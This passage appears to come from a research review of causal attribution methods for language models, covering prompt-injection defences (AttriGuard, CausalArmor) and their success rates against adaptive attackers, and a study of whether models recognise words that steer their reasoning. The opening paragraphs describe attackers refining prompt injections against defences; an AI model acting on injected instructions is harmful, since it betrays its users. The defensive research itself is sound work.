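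AttriGuard stopped every fixed attack in tests on four models, but it reduced usefulness by about 3% and roughly doubled token use. Attackers who knew the defence and could refine their attacks against it succeeded 6.6% of the time on Gemini-2.5, compared with 29.5% to 82.0% against other defences. CausalArmor was tested against an attacker that adapted to the conversation, which is easier to defend against than one that optimises against the scores.

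Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Armor*, the slides for their conference talk, say the remaining open question is whether the small proxy's scores match the agent's. They can't compute the scores of closed models, so they judge the proxy by how many attacks it detects. Detection improved little once the proxy had more than 8 billion parameters. This test is reasonable for a defence, but it doesn't show that the proxy identifies what influenced the larger model in ordinary use.

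### Do models know which words steer their reasoning?

Jiang and colleagues asked whether a model can recognise its own dependence on a word. Their word-by-word JSD scores had isolated spikes, some of them far back in the text, so influence did not simply fade with distance.

One study tested whether models can recognise pivot words, which are words whose deletion changes the model's top choice for the next word. For each pivot word, the researchers showed the same model the problem and the reasoning so far, with the word marked, and asked whether deleting it would change the next word. The correct answer was always yes. They tested two Qwen-3.5 models and two Gemma-3 models on 100 questions from each of three benchmarks, covering school maths, common misconceptions and general knowledge. The Qwen models answered no for 31.3% to 79.7% of the pivot words, depending on the model and benchmark,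 and the Gemma models for 10.7% to 46.4%. The larger model in each family was often no better than the smaller one.

These rates cover only words that did change the prediction, so a model that always answered no would score 100%. To judge whether a model can tell pivot words from others, we would also need to know how often it answers no for words that changed nothing. Many of the questions may also be nearly impossible to answer by reading. In the earlier example with "and", the top two choices were nearly tied, so a small disturbance could reverse them.

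Other models gave similar answers to Qwen's, which suggests that its verdicts have little to do with self-knowledge. Jiang and colleagues gave the same questions about maths problems to GPT-5.6, Gemini-3.1 and human annotators. Their agreement with Qwen, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.55 to 0.66 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). GPT-5.6 has no access to Qwen's internal workings, so both models are probably judging whether the word looks important on the page.

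A related test measured how much each prompt word influenced the whole response. When removing a word changed the response's average log-probability by at least 0.1 nats per token, the models denied any dependence on it 9.1% to 68.0% of the time. Denials were usually less common for words with stronger influence. On the misconceptions benchmark, the smallest Qwen model's denial rate was 68.0% at this threshold and 29.4% at 0.5 nats, but only 17 words passed the higher threshold.

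### What suppressing one word achieved

The researchers then tried to improve the models' answers. They ranked the words of the prompt by influence and asked the model in turn whether each was relevant. They suppressed the first word it judged irrelevant by zeroing that word's cached keys and values, and had the model answer again. They measured influence as the absolute change in the response's average log-probability, so the result is not direct evidence for the JSD.

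The largest gain was on the school maths benchmark GSM8K with Qwen-3.5-4B, where accuracy rose from 72.3% to 81.2%, or 8.9 points. Of the questions where the researchers suppressed a word, 13.5% went from wrong to right and 4.6% from right to wrong. These are the results for different choices of word:

| Word suppressed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 72.3% |
| Most influential word, whatever the model's judgement | 44.2% |
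| Most influential word that the model judged necessary | 71.7% |
| Random candidate | 73.5% |
| Least influential word judged irrelevant | 74.5% |
| Random word judged irrelevant, other than the top one | 75.6% |
| Most influential word judged irrelevant | 81.2% |

Jiang and colleagues attribute the gap between 44.2% and 81.2% mainly to the model's judgement, but the table suggests that something else contributed too. The model judged the most influential word in each question either irrelevant or necessary, so suppressing that word should give the same answer as one of those two conditions. They failed on 18.8% and 28.3% of questions, so the unfiltered condition should have failed on at most 47.1%, but it failed on 55.8%. The conditions must therefore have drawn on different sets of words. This is most likely because the main method excludes numbers, as the paper says of some of its other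 tests, while the unfiltered condition could erase a quantity that the calculation needed.

Comparing against other words judged irrelevant is fairer. Choosing the most influential of them added 5.6 points over choosing one at random, so ranking by influence helped.

The average improvement over five benchmarks was smaller, at 3.9 points for the smallest model and 1.1 to 1.5 points for the other three. When the smallest model sampled its answers on 300 of the maths questions instead of always taking the most likely token, accuracy rose 5.5 points, from 74.1% to 79.6%.

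### Irrelevant, or only influential?

The researchers describe these words as semantically irrelevant. As evidence, three of the paper's authors reviewed 150 pivot words that Qwen-3.5-4B had disowned and judged 87% superfluous to the reasoning step. Each rated a different set of 50, so there is no measure of how well they agreed.

A word that adds nothing for a human reader can still affect how a model processes a prompt. *LLM-Microscope* (2025) reports that deleting function words and punctuation consistently lowered performance, and that models often store information about the context at these tokens. If a model stores a summary of the preceding clause at "and", deleting "and" removes that summary too.

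Meaningless text can change a model's prediction. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put irrelevant text in front of benchmark questions. Overall accuracy barely changed, but individual answers did, and even made-up words of random characters could shift predictions markedly. A changed prediction therefore doesn't show that a word's meaning mattered.

Jiang and colleagues accept part of this. They write that the gains from suppression are evidence of influence and don't prove that a word is irrelevant. They also acknowledge that the question they used to choose which words to suppress was leading, because it told the model that words such as "the" and "and" are almost always filler. They didn't try a neutral version. Using GPT-5.6 or Gemini-3.1 as the judge gave slightly higher accuracy on the maths problems for Qwen-3.5-4B, so the gain doesn't depend on the model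 judging itself.

Replacing the word instead of deleting it would be a useful further test. If deleting "and" changes the prediction but swapping it for "plus" doesn't, the model is probably responding to the broken grammar or the shift in position. If only replacements with a different meaning change the prediction, the word's meaning matters.

### How the three designs differ

| | Liu and colleagues | *CausalArmor* | Jiang and colleagues |
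|---|---|---|---|
| Span | All text from one role | The user's request or one tool result | One word |
| Readout | First token of the reply | The whole proposed action | Next token, or the whole response |
| Metric | JSD | Signed log-probability drop per token | JSD and change of top choice, or absolute change in log-probability |
| Main control | System prompt moved to the end | Score of the user's own request | Other words suppressed, and other judges |

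None of the three studies compares its scores with those of placebo spans. *CausalArmor* and the study by Liu and colleagues each compare two real spans, which cancels some of the effect of removal itself, but only if the spans are alike, unlike a 2,000-word web page and a one-line request. For the word-level study, a placebo test would show how often deleting an arbitrary function word changes the next token. If that happens often, the pivot words are unremarkable.

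Liu and colleagues could also have used the signed measure. In the conflict over capital letters, it would show how much each message raises or lowers the probability that the reply starts with a word in capitals. The system prompt should raise it, the user's rule should lower it, and the essay topic should make little difference. This would separate the effect of the format conflict from the effect of the task, which the JSD combines.
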